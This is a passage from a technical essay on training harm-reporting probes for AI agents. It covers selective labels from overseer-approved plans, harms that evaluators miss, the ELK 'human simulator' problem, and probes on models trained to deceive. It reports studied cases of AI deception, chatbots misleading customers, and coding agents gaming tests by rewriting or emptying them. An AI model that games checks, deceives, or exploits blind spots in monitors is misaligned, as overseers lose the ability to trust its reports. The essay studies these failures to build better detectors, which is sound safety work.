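In their simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried the standard remedy of reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones. When they estimated the chance of testing from X alone, AUROC among untested patients was 0.378, the same as with no weighting. When they used the true chance of testing, which also depends on the clinical sign, AUROC rose to 0.638. Training on only the visible form of the disease also gave 0.638.

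For example, the overseer approves one deletion in five, so weighting on X counts each approved deletion five times. The 200 approved deletions then count as 1,000, but 2% of them are still harmful. Weighting on X can change how much deletions count relative to ordinary plans, but not the harm rate among deletions.

Now suppose the overseer also approves 40 of the 800 deletions without a backup, chosen at random, and 20 of them cause harm. Without weighting, the reporter learns a harm rate of 24 in 240, or 10%. If someone has recorded which plans had backups, training can give each of the 40 a weight of 20, because the overseer approved one in twenty of the plans without a backup. The 40 then count as 800 plans, 400 of them harmful. Adding the 200 backed-up deletions gives 404 harmful plans in 1,000, which is the true rate. Training uses the backup records only to set the weights, so the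 reporter's input is still only X.

This correction fails if nobody recorded what the overseer knew, or if the overseer never approves a deletion without a backup. When the decision-maker has information the algorithm lacks, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial identification, which means the data can only narrow the answer to a range.

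### Doctors select the sick, overseers select the safe

The ECG study is an imperfect analogy because its bias is in the opposite direction. Doctors test patients they suspect are ill, so tested patients are sicker than untested patients with the same ECG, and a model trained on them gives scores that are too high for everyone else. Overseers approve plans they believe are safe, so approved plans are safer than rejected plans with the same X, and a reporter trained on them gives scores that are too low for rejected plans. In the odds formula, a is greater than b for the doctors and less than b for the overseer.

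Both kinds of selection can still reverse a ranking. A reassuring ECG looks dangerous because doctors order the test only when something else worries them. With plans the error runs the other way, because the overseer approves an alarming plan only when something else is reassuring, which makes the plan look safe. This is worse for a harm reporter, since it gives false reassurance about exactly the plans that deserve suspicion.

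Intensive care provides a medical example of selection in the same direction as the overseer's. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient who seems unlikely to recover, so nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest. The outcome under continued treatment was known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had limited treatment or another fatal condition had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued.

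Two models trained only on the known outcomes had AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.882 on patients with known outcomes. For the other patients, the models' predicted chances of recovery differed from the experts' average estimate by a mean of about 0.41, mostly because the models' predictions were much higher. The models used a few facts, such as age, heart rhythm and a score for movement, while the treating doctors could draw on far more. The information the models lacked is a plausible reason for the gap, but extrapolation error could also contribute. The experts may be wrong too, especially if they share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment.

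The problem can also arise inside the world model, before any probe reads it. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, -0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. The agent sees which bear it has met, but its predictive model receives only the sequence of actions. If the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, the model learns to predict a reward close to 1 for visiting the forest and hugging, even though hugging whichever bear appears gives an average reward of only 0.25.

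A planner that relies on this model will choose the forest over staying at home, although staying at home earns a reward of 0.6 and even perfect behavior in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. Rezende and colleagues also generated 500 random behavior policies and found that the model's predictions became more overoptimistic as the policy that supplied its data improved. Similarly, a world model trained on the results of approved plans could learn that deletions end well, and this error would be larger with a more careful overseer.

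### Dependence without imitation

The reporter in the deletion example depends heavily on the overseer, but it does not copy the overseer's opinion. The overseer rejects 80% of deletions and no ordinary plans, and the reporter scores deletions as the safer of the two. The difference becomes clearer when the overseer's policy changes and the plans stay the same:

| Overseer's policy on the 1,000 deletions | Share rejected | Harm rate the reporter learns | True harm rate |
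|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 0% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Approve half, chosen at random | 50% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Approve those with a backup, and half of the rest at random | 40% | 34% | 40.4% |
| Approve only those with a backup | 80% | 2% | 40.4% |

A verdict reporter's score would follow the second column. The outcome-trained reporter's score stays at the true rate when the overseer rejects plans at random, and falls when the overseer decides based on whether backups exist. The score falls further as the overseer rejects more of the deletions without backups, which makes deletions look safer than they are.

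Economists have found the same pattern in discrimination. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider a hiring manager who demands more of applicants from one group. The few the manager hires from that group are unusually good in ways their files don't record. A model trained on the performance of past hires therefore rates the group more highly than it would if the manager were fair. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that it occurs when the manager has relevant information the model lacks and hires everyone above a threshold of predicted performance. A model trained to predict the manager's decisions inherits the bias instead.

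Rambachan and Roth checked both predictions in a simulation built from records of police searches in New York, where officers select people under suspicion, as the doctors do. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. They also deleted some searches so that the remaining ones reflected different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on whether a search found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of its ranking, while the model trained to predict whether officers would search put more of them there.

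Bias reversal depends on accurate outcome labels. Rambachan and Roth assume that the record of each search is correct. They note that officers could introduce a separate bias by fabricating evidence against some people or ignoring real evidence against others.

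## Can outcome labels separate real harm from harm that people notice?

Training on approved plans rewards a reporter for predicting consequences only if the outcome labels are true. People or monitoring programs produce those labels, and they can record only the harms they notice. If they consistently overlook one kind of harm, training rewards the reporter for overlooking it too. Outcome labels alone therefore can't separate real harm from noticed harm, although they do better than judgments made in advance.

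Let m be the probability that evaluators miss a harm when an approved plan with a given X causes one. If they never record a harm that did not happen, the reporter learns

P(L=1 | X, A=1) = (1 − m) · P(Y=1 | X, A=1)

The most important factor is whether the share of harms that evaluators miss varies with the kind of plan. If they miss a quarter of all harms at random, every score is a quarter too low, but the ranking of plans stays the same. But deletions from an old archive might destroy customer data 40% of the time, with people noticing one loss in ten, while changes to the live order table destroy data 10% of the time and people always notice. The reporter would then learn 4% for the archive and 10% for the order table. It would wrongly rank the archive deletions as safer, even if the overseer had no private information and the reporter had seen thousands of examples of each.

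### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues worked through this problem for an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, so the predicted video looks just as good. The predictor presumably represents the difference somewhere, since it has to account for the picture to predict the video.

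People give the training cases hindsight labels by watching the video from before and after the actions and answering questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A reporter can reproduce these labels in two ways.

A *direct translator* is a consequence reporter. It finds the answer in the predictor's representation and puts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator searches the points inside the vault for a diamond. A *human simulator* is an evaluation simulator. It takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, then predicts what a person would conclude from them.

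If people answer every training question correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only on cases that would fool people, and the training set contains none. But if people make a predictable mistake in training, such as answering "yes" whenever a thief leaves a picture that looks good, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator does not. Training then penalizes the direct translator for its correct answers.

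In the original server agent example, people discovered all 70 losses among the 700 approved plans, so the two kinds of reporter would tie. Suppose instead that 20 of the 70 losses affect files that nobody opens, and nobody discovers those losses. X shows how often people open each file. Both reporters below give each of the 630 harmless plans a score of 0.01.

| | Score on 50 noticed losses | Score on 20 unnoticed losses | Average log loss on labels | AUROC against L | AUROC against Y |
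|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence reporter | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evaluation simulator | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A team that used labeled plans to choose between them would choose the evaluation simulator. Calculating the last column would require finding the 20 hidden losses.

The simulator's advantage depends on X containing a clue about what people will notice. If X did not show how often people open files, no reporter could distinguish the 20 losses from the 50. The best score for each of the 70 would be 0.71, and all 70 would still rank above every harmless plan. Unfortunately, a world model is likely to contain such clues. If it learns to predict complaints, alerts and later messages from staff, it has to represent what people will notice.

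Christiano and colleagues also asked how many labeling mistakes training could tolerate if some other feature of training favored the direct translator. If the reporter needs only 10,000 labels, they argue, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable, presumably because most training sets of that size would then contain no errors. With a billion labels, the same standard requires an error rate of about one in a billion. The server agent's reporter has only 700 labels, but 20 are wrong. A strong tendency toward honesty might outweigh 20 errors. Christiano and colleagues argue that it is very hard to predict whether labeling mistakes will be a serious obstacle until researchers know how many errors such a tendency can outweigh.

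They suggest two ways to reduce the errors. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, while a second AI system points out how the person might be mistaken. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in disputed cases and recheck them. But leaving out doubtful cases has a drawback for a harm reporter, because it filters the plans again, this time in favor of those with obvious outcomes.

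### Harms that pass two checks

Every harm in the training set came from a plan that a human overseer had checked and approved. This can greatly increase the share of harms that evaluators miss. Suppose evaluators would have noticed all 180 harms from the rejected plans if those plans had run. They would then have missed 20 of 250 harms, or 8%. In the actual training set, they miss 20 of 70, or 29%. The rate is higher because the overseer removed the harms that were easiest to recognize, not because the evaluators got worse.

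This effect depends on the overseer and the evaluators having similar blind spots, and they may not. A person who reads only the text of a command can easily overlook a link into live storage, but a customer who can't find an invoice will notice the loss. Labels are most trustworthy for harms like this one, which produce their own evidence, and least trustworthy when the person who approved the plan also judges the result using the same dashboard and assumptions. The problem gets worse if the planner comes to favor plans whose harm goes unnoticed.

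Better-informed evaluators help separate real harm from noticed harm, but only partly. Christiano and colleagues considered an operator who secretly tampers with the vault's camera and then labels the case, knowing what really happened. In the server example, an engineer could hide a data loss in a test copy and record it as harm. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would miss the hidden data loss, which would increase its training loss. But a reporter that checks for every kind of tampering an engineer could think of would do as well in training as a direct translator, and would still miss data loss caused by a mechanism no engineer understands.

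For present-day software agents, harm that humans cannot understand seems a less pressing problem than harm that nobody has checked for. A file comparison would reveal the 20 hidden losses in the example, but nobody has run one. Training cannot distinguish these two kinds of harm, because both enter the data with L = 0.

### What hindsight changes

*RLHS* measured how much hindsight adds to judgments made on the spot. In its experiments, chatbots advised customers on which of three products to choose, and only the chatbot could see each product's features. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome of the purchase and judged which conversation was better.

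In one version, the judge compared the conversations right after the customer's decision. In the other, it first learned whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers scored the decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

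Training the chatbot on immediate feedback raised customer satisfaction, but the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that no option met the requirement.

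The researchers then tested chatbots of both kinds with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally right after deciding. Only the outcome revealed that one of them had misled people.

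*RLHS* explains that a simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising expectations. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its errors are unrelated to what the chatbot said.

This is a good reason to train a harm reporter on hindsight labels rather than foresight verdicts, but we learn little from it about harms that evaluators overlook afterwards. In the simulation, the judge learned about the feature that the customer cared about. If the television had also had a dangerous power supply that the simulation left out, hindsight feedback would not have discouraged the chatbot from recommending the television. The human study also had a selective-labels problem, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products they had turned down.

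### What the impossibility theorems prove

Later work considers the harder case where evaluators cannot determine the truth even afterwards. Friedl and colleagues turned the argument about the vault into two theorems.

In their model, an agent answers a question about a hidden fact Y. An evaluator forms its best guess of Y, called E, from whatever it can observe. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. An answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the agent considers most likely. An agent is *robustly capable* if it gives the answer with the highest expected reward under every set of conditions considered. For a harm reporter, Y is the harm and E corresponds to the hindsight label L.

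Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* during training. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. Given this definition, the proof takes only a few steps.

1. The reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the best answer is the evaluator's most likely one.
2. A robustly capable agent gives the best answer.
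3. Such an agent also has an accurate model of its environment, by an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, so its own best guess is the most likely truth.
4. Its answer therefore differs from its best guess, which makes the agent dishonest.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that every robustly capable agent in this situation is an evaluation simulator. The labelling errors on the 20 losses in files that nobody opens are learnable, because X shows both that the loss will happen and that nobody will record it. If evaluators had instead missed 20 of the 70 losses at random, the most likely label for each loss would still be "harm", and yes-or-no answers would stay honest, but the scores of a reporter that outputs probabilities would fall to 0.71.

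The theorem assumes optimal answers, but a real reporter may fall short in a way that helps. A probe with too little capacity to learn that losses in unopened files are an exception will keep flagging those losses. The proof also covers only the training conditions in which the mistakes occur, so a reporter could copy the evaluators' mistake about unopened files and still report real harm everywhere else.

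Theorem 5.2 concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. The engineer labels every program in the training set correctly but would miss a subtle, deliberately hidden bug. During training, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer will think" lead to the same answers. An agent that follows the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training but wrong about the hidden bug. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, it may produce this one.

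Friedl and colleagues call a method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The two need not be equally likely. The theorem would hold even if training produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000, as long as the developers could not rule out the other result. The word "may" in the theorem therefore means only that training could go wrong, and the theorem does not estimate how often it does.

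The conclusion also follows almost directly from the premise. If a method might produce any capable agent, and the evaluation simulator is a capable agent, then the method might produce the simulator. The proof is useful mainly because it shows that perfect feedback does not rule out the simulator. A developer who wants to guarantee honesty must therefore find something in training, besides correct answers, that favors it.

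Other assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to harm reporters. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address how to translate an unfamiliar representation. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the answer affects only the reward, which is false once harm scores influence which plans run.

### Could something else favor honesty?

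Two reporters that score equally well in training may not be equally easy to learn. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. A penalty on complexity might therefore favor the translator.

Christiano and colleagues answer with a case in which the translator's dictionary is longer than the simulator's model of human reasoning. They use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks single cells, while people think of large objects that drift across the grid. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells that makes up each object. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to move, and these can stay short as the objects get bigger. A penalty on computing time can fail in a similar way if simulating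 people takes less computation than extracting answers from a huge predictor.

They also considered rewarding a reporter for using information from early in the predictor's computation, since the predictor might compute whether the thief takes the diamond before it computes whether a viewer could tell. But a careful thief could tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if the tampering succeeds. The predictor could then compute that viewers will see nothing wrong before it computes whether a theft takes place, and the reward would favor a reporter that describes what viewers will see over one that reports whether the diamond was stolen.

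The research group behind the 2021 report then offered prizes for better ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a counterexample to each main family of proposals. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".)

One winning proposal was to penalize abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a fake picture might go up in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on until it goes up between two frames. The thefts are almost identical, but a human simulator switches suddenly from "stolen" to "safe" when the picture goes up too fast to see, while a direct translator keeps answering "stolen". However, the predictor's internal state may change just as abruptly. If it stores facts as something like sentences, adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's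 meaning, so a direct translator's answers have to jump too.

Other entrants proposed inspecting the reporter for signs that it predicts human behavior. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce a scrambled human simulator, whose workings give no useful clue to what it computes. This problem also bears on a suggestion by Friedl and colleagues to provide feedback using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They prove their theorem for training that depends only on an agent's behavior. A harm reporter already reads the internals of a world model, but ordinary training still scores the reporter by its output, so the theorem applies.

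These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, however unlikely. The complexity penalty, for example, might work well with the predictors that people actually build.

A linear probe is too simple to model human reasoning, so it can't simulate evaluators from scratch. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor already has to model human behavior, and that a reporter could reuse that model. If the world model represents "the data is gone" and "somebody will complain" as two directions in its internal state, a probe can read either one equally easily, so the probe's simplicity gives no reason to expect an honest reporter.

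A probe may instead pick up whichever feature stands out more. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a language model when people can't supply labels for the task itself. Some used no labels. Another trained a probe on an easy task with known answers, comparing the size of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder questions.

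In one experiment, the methods had to classify public statements either by whether they were true or by their political leaning, depending on the prompt. Most did well on political leaning and badly on truth, because political leaning was the more prominent feature. No method was reliable across all the experiments, and combining methods helped only partly. A harm reporter has labels for its own task, which gives it an advantage over these methods. But where those labels fit real harm and noticed harm equally well, these results give little reason to expect that training will teach it to report real harm.

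### When two labels coincide in training

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case in which the two candidate labels are easy to separate. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the correct bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so neither letter has a fixed meaning.

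The prescribed answer is the same as the true bit when the model talks to an ally and the opposite when it talks to a rival. A probe trained to detect the true bit only on ally conversations therefore gets the same training as a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival conversations, its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1, so a higher AUROC for the prescribed answer means a lower one for the true bit.

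Jayabahu trained one probe on ally conversations and another on both kinds, then tested both on rival conversations that neither had seen. These are results from the final layer of several models:

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for the true bit, trained on allies only | AUROC for the true bit, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
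| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, with larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three models, the probe trained on allies ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation shows that the information was still there, though the first result alone might suggest that the model had erased or hidden it.

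The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had more data, with 700 examples compared with about 350 for the probe trained on allies alone. Jayabahu did not compare them using equal numbers of examples. More ally conversations could not have separated the two labels, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating them rather than from the extra data.

Identical labels do not always lead to the wrong reading. The last two models had not learned to deceive properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and their ally-trained probes tracked the truth fairly well. The two Llama models started from the same base and learned the same task with different step and batch sizes, yet their ally-trained probes scored 0.056 and 0.815. The labels alone did not determine what the probe tracked, which also depended on the details of the model's training.

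A second experiment shows the same thing without reward training. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted on the resulting ally conversations with one fitted earlier on a reference wording and then frozen. Both were perfect on ally conversations they had not seen, so standard validation would have rated them equal. On the same rival conversations, however, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

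Freezing a probe does not always solve the problem. Jayabahu also moved frozen probes, trained on both kinds of conversation, to a task in which the model had to infer the secret bit by comparing two quantities. On one model the frozen probe fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. In the original task the prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model had worked out. Prompts never state harm in this way, so the task with the inferred bit is the closer comparison, but no model that Jayabahu tested on it deceived rivals reliably.

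Results also depended on which layer the probe read. In the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the final layer, the same kind of probe reached 1.000 at some earlier layers. This resembles the idea of reading the predictor before it computes what people will believe. Reading earlier worked in this game, but the careful thief case shows why it might not always work.

When every training plan is approved, noticed harm corresponds to the prescribed answer in the experiment. The overseer's verdict can't, because it is the same for every plan. The experiment therefore supports the worry that a reporter will learn what evaluators notice, but not the worry that it will learn what the overseer approves.

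The failure would also differ from the probe's, whose ranking reversed because a rival always gets the opposite of the truth. An unnoticed loss gets the same label as a harmless plan, so an evaluation simulator would give both low scores. Among plans whose effects nobody would notice, its AUROC would be about 0.5, meaning it would rank harmful plans above harmless ones about as often as below them.

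Jayabahu's remedy requires true labels for cases in which the two labels differ. Hindsight labels are wrong when harm goes unnoticed, and running more approved plans under the same evaluators only adds more hidden losses labeled "no harm". Somebody has to check some plans more thoroughly, for example by comparing every file with a backup. If the server team did this for a random 350 of its 700 approved plans, it would find about 10 of the 20 hidden losses. It should then train the reporter on the checked plans alone, because the unchecked plans would still include about 10 losses labeled "no harm".

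## What happens when rejected plans are labelled harmful by default?

A harm reporter trained only on approved plans can't reduce its training loss by copying the overseer's verdict, but it may give "wipe the live customer database" a harm score of 0.01 because no similar plan was ever run. A developer who sees that score will want some rejected plans in the training set. Those plans have no recorded outcomes, and the easiest substitute is to label them all harmful. The overseer's verdict then becomes part of the training target, so the reporter can reduce its loss by copying it.

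Medical researchers often use a similar rule and label untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give two reasons. Reading patients' charts to find the true diagnosis costs too much for a large database, and a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction whom doctors test. Many sepsis models also use a definition of the disease that requires a laboratory result, so a patient without one counts as negative.

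A default label can also be introduced by accident. If the training code treats a missing incident report as "no incident", it labels every rejected plan harmless. This is the opposite default, but it makes the label depend on the overseer's decision in the same way, so evidence about either default helps us understand the other.

### The mixed target

Let T be the filled-in target, and suppose that the outcome labels on approved plans are true. T is 1 if the overseer rejected the plan, or approved it and it caused harm. No plan falls into both cases, so the probabilities add:

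P(T=1 | x) = P(A=0 | x) + P(A=1, Y=1 | x)

Here x is a particular value of X. In the running example, T is positive for 370 of the 1,000 plans. Of these, the overseer rejected 300, and the other 70 are approved plans that caused harm. Of the 300 rejected plans, 120 are harmless and so have the wrong label.

| Reporter | Errors against T | Errors against real harm (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reporter | 70 | 190 |
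| Perfect consequence reporter | 120 | 0 |
| Flags every plan that looks dangerous or follows the link | 0 | 120 |

A perfect consequence reporter therefore looks worse in training than a verdict reporter. The verdict reporter disagrees with T only on harmful plans that the overseer approved, and the consequence reporter disagrees with T only on harmless plans that the overseer rejected. Copying wins when

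P(A=1, Y=1) < P(A=0, Y=0)

Adding P(A=0, Y=1) to both sides gives a simpler version:

P(Y=1) < P(A=0)

So a reporter that copies the overseer's decisions has a lower error than one that predicts consequences perfectly whenever the overseer rejects more plans than would cause harm. In the example, the overseer rejects 30% of plans, and 25% would cause harm. If the overseer had rejected only 20%, the consequence reporter would have had the lower error, whichever plans were rejected.

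Cautious overseers will often meet this condition, since they reject many harmless plans to avoid a few harmful ones. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans, presumably often because they wanted something else. With the default label, copying those users' decisions would fit the training labels better than predicting harm, unless more than 39% of the plans were harmful.

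Unnoticed harm gives copying the overseer's verdict a further advantage. If nobody discovers 20 of the 70 losses from approved plans, the verdict reporter's errors against the recorded labels fall from 70 to 50, while the consequence reporter's rise from 120 to 140.

### What the reporter learns from it

In the table above, the reporter that best predicts T flags any plan that looks dangerous or follows the link into live storage. It copies neither the verdict nor the consequence, because it has learned to flag real harm that the overseer missed but also to repeat the overseer's 120 false alarms.

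To see how the two signals combine for plans that are harder to tell apart, consider when T is 0. This happens only if a plan is harmless and the overseer approves it. As before, let π be the fraction of plans with a given X that would cause harm, and let b be the probability that the overseer approves a harmless one. Then

P(T=1 | x) = 1 − b · (1 − π)

The probability that the overseer approves a *harmful* plan no longer appears, because a harmful plan gets T = 1 whether or not the overseer catches it. The only wrong labels are on harmless plans that the overseer rejected.

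Suppose the server agent proposes three kinds of plan, and the overseer cannot tell the harmful plans from the harmless ones within any kind:

| Kind of plan | Would cause harm | Approved | Score learned from outcomes alone | Score learned from filled-in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log clean-up | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Database migration | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Permission change | 20% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.28 |

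The overseer dislikes migrations, so the reporter gives them harm scores almost three times as high as those of equally dangerous clean-ups. It also ranks them above permission changes, which are twice as dangerous. A reporter trained on outcomes alone would have scored all three kinds correctly.

The default leaves the ranking intact if the overseer is at least as willing to approve harmless plans of a safer kind as harmless plans of a more dangerous kind. In the formula, b and 1 − π then rise together, so the order of the scores matches the order of the risks, although the scores are still too high. The ranking goes wrong when the overseer's suspicion depends on something other than risk, as it does for migrations.

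Labelling rejected plans harmful by default can even correct a reversed ranking. When the overseer approved only deletions with a tested backup, the reporter gave deletions a score of 0.02 and ordinary plans 0.05. With the default labels added, deletions get 0.80 and ordinary plans still get 0.05. The score for deletions is about twice their true harm rate of 40.4%, but the order is now right, and the AUROC on all 2,000 plans rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

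Filling in the labels also helps in the running example. The ordinary linear probe, which learned to flag only the link, had an AUROC of 0.64 on all 1,000 plans. The best predictor of T has an AUROC of 0.92, because 60% of the rejected plans were harmful, so flagging every rejected plan is better than flagging none. But a reporter that extrapolates well would not benefit. One that reads missing customer data directly from the predicted end state already ranks every harmful plan above every harmless one, and training on the filled-in labels would teach it to raise its scores on 120 harmless rejected plans.

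Whether the default helps depends on how well the reporter would have judged rejected plans without it. The developer can't measure this with labeled plans.

### A screen that labeled the rest honest

The closest experiment with probes on a language model used the opposite default, and used software tests instead of an overseer as the gate. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect coding agents that cheat, for example by rewriting the tests or printing the expected answers. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. In some attempts the model could edit the tests, and in others the tests were read-only.

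A second language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each run contained a shortcut. To limit the work, a screen initially sent the judge only runs that passed or changed the visible tests and whose solutions met a minimum length. Every other run counted as honest. For read-only problems, this nearly amounted to labelling a run honest whenever it failed the tests.

The researchers later had the judge read much of what the screen had skipped. About 7% of the read-only runs that failed the tests were unsuccessful attempts to cheat. On the editable problems, the screen had skipped 4,292 runs in which the model emptied the test file and wrote no solution, and 95.5% of them were shortcuts. Completing the labels identified 8,413 more shortcuts, about a quarter of the known total, that had previously been labelled "honest".

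Jiang and colleagues could then take detectors trained on the screened labels and score them against both sets. The "fixed readouts" are linear probes on the model's average or last internal state. The learned heads instead find the most informative tokens in the text that the model is writing: one averages the eight highest-scoring tokens, and the other learns how much weight to give each token. These are the results on read-only problems, where AUROC compares runs on the same problem:

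| Detector trained on screened labels | AUROC against screened labels | AUROC against completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readouts | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Learned head, eight highest tokens | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Learned head, weighted tokens | 0.975 | 0.996 |

The fixed readouts scored best on the screened labels but worst on the completed ones. According to Jiang and colleagues, the readouts had partly learned whether a run passed the tests. The learned heads ranked failed shortcuts above honest failures, even though training had labeled both as honest, and this lowered their scores on the screened labels. A developer with only the screened labels would have chosen the wrong detector.

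The differences are small on read-only problems but large on the emptied test files, where the fixed readouts ranked the shortcuts above honest failures only 16% of the time and the head that averages the eight highest tokens did so 80% of the time. A likely reason is that failed attempts to print the expected answers look much like successful ones, which had correct labels, whereas the emptied test files were a recognizable group in which nearly every label was wrong. Plans of a kind that the overseer always rejects would form a similar group if many of them were harmless.

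The researchers kept the default label for the remaining 36,661 runs, which failed the visible tests and left them unchanged. A random sample of 901 of these runs contained only 5 shortcuts, so the default was right for more than 99% of the sample. They could check this because the judge only had to read a transcript, but checking whether a rejected plan would have destroyed data may require running it.

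### Training on success instead of attempts

Another experiment in *HACKTRACE* deliberately narrowed the positive label from all shortcuts to successful exploits, which pass the visible tests but fail a hidden set. A shortcut that failed the visible tests became a negative example.

On problems with editable tests, detectors that read internal states and were trained this way ranked successful exploits well, with AUROCs of 0.882–0.987, but their AUROCs fell to 0.133–0.650 when ranking all shortcut attempts. Detectors trained on attempts reached 0.962–0.998. The effect was much weaker on read-only problems, where learned heads stayed at about 0.99 with either target.

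Jiang and colleagues report that pass status alone does not explain the reversal, although some evidence suggests that the success-trained detectors had learned to recognize runs that pass. A probe trained to predict passing did so with an AUROC of 0.98 and scored 0.35 on shortcut attempts. But when the researchers compared only runs that had failed the visible tests, so that pass status could not distinguish them, one success-trained detector still scored 0.47, and another, which reads the model's state after a question about its honesty, scored 0.16.

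Removing failed shortcuts from the negative examples raised those two figures to only 0.55 and 0.64. The small number of positives doesn't explain the low scores either, because detectors trained on attempts, with the same number of positives from the same problems, scored 0.94 and 0.99 on the failed runs. Whatever the remaining cause, detectors trained on a single label that combined what the agent did with whether it got past a gate could not recognize the behavior by itself.

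### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Recording untested patients as healthy involves the same arithmetic as labelling rejected plans harmful, except that the default is the good outcome instead of the bad one. A plan counts as safe only if the overseer approved it and it did no harm, and a patient counts as ill only if a doctor ordered a test and it came back positive. The condition for keeping the ranking should therefore apply here too, so doctors must be at least as likely to test ill patients in a higher-risk group as ill patients in a lower-risk group.

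Chang and colleagues proved results of this kind and checked them in simulations. Each simulated patient had a risk score determined by ten measurements, and patients who scored at least 5 had the disease. Doctors tested everyone above a threshold score and a small fraction of the rest. As the researchers raised the threshold for one of two groups from 5 to 7, more and more of that group's ill patients went untested and were labelled "healthy".

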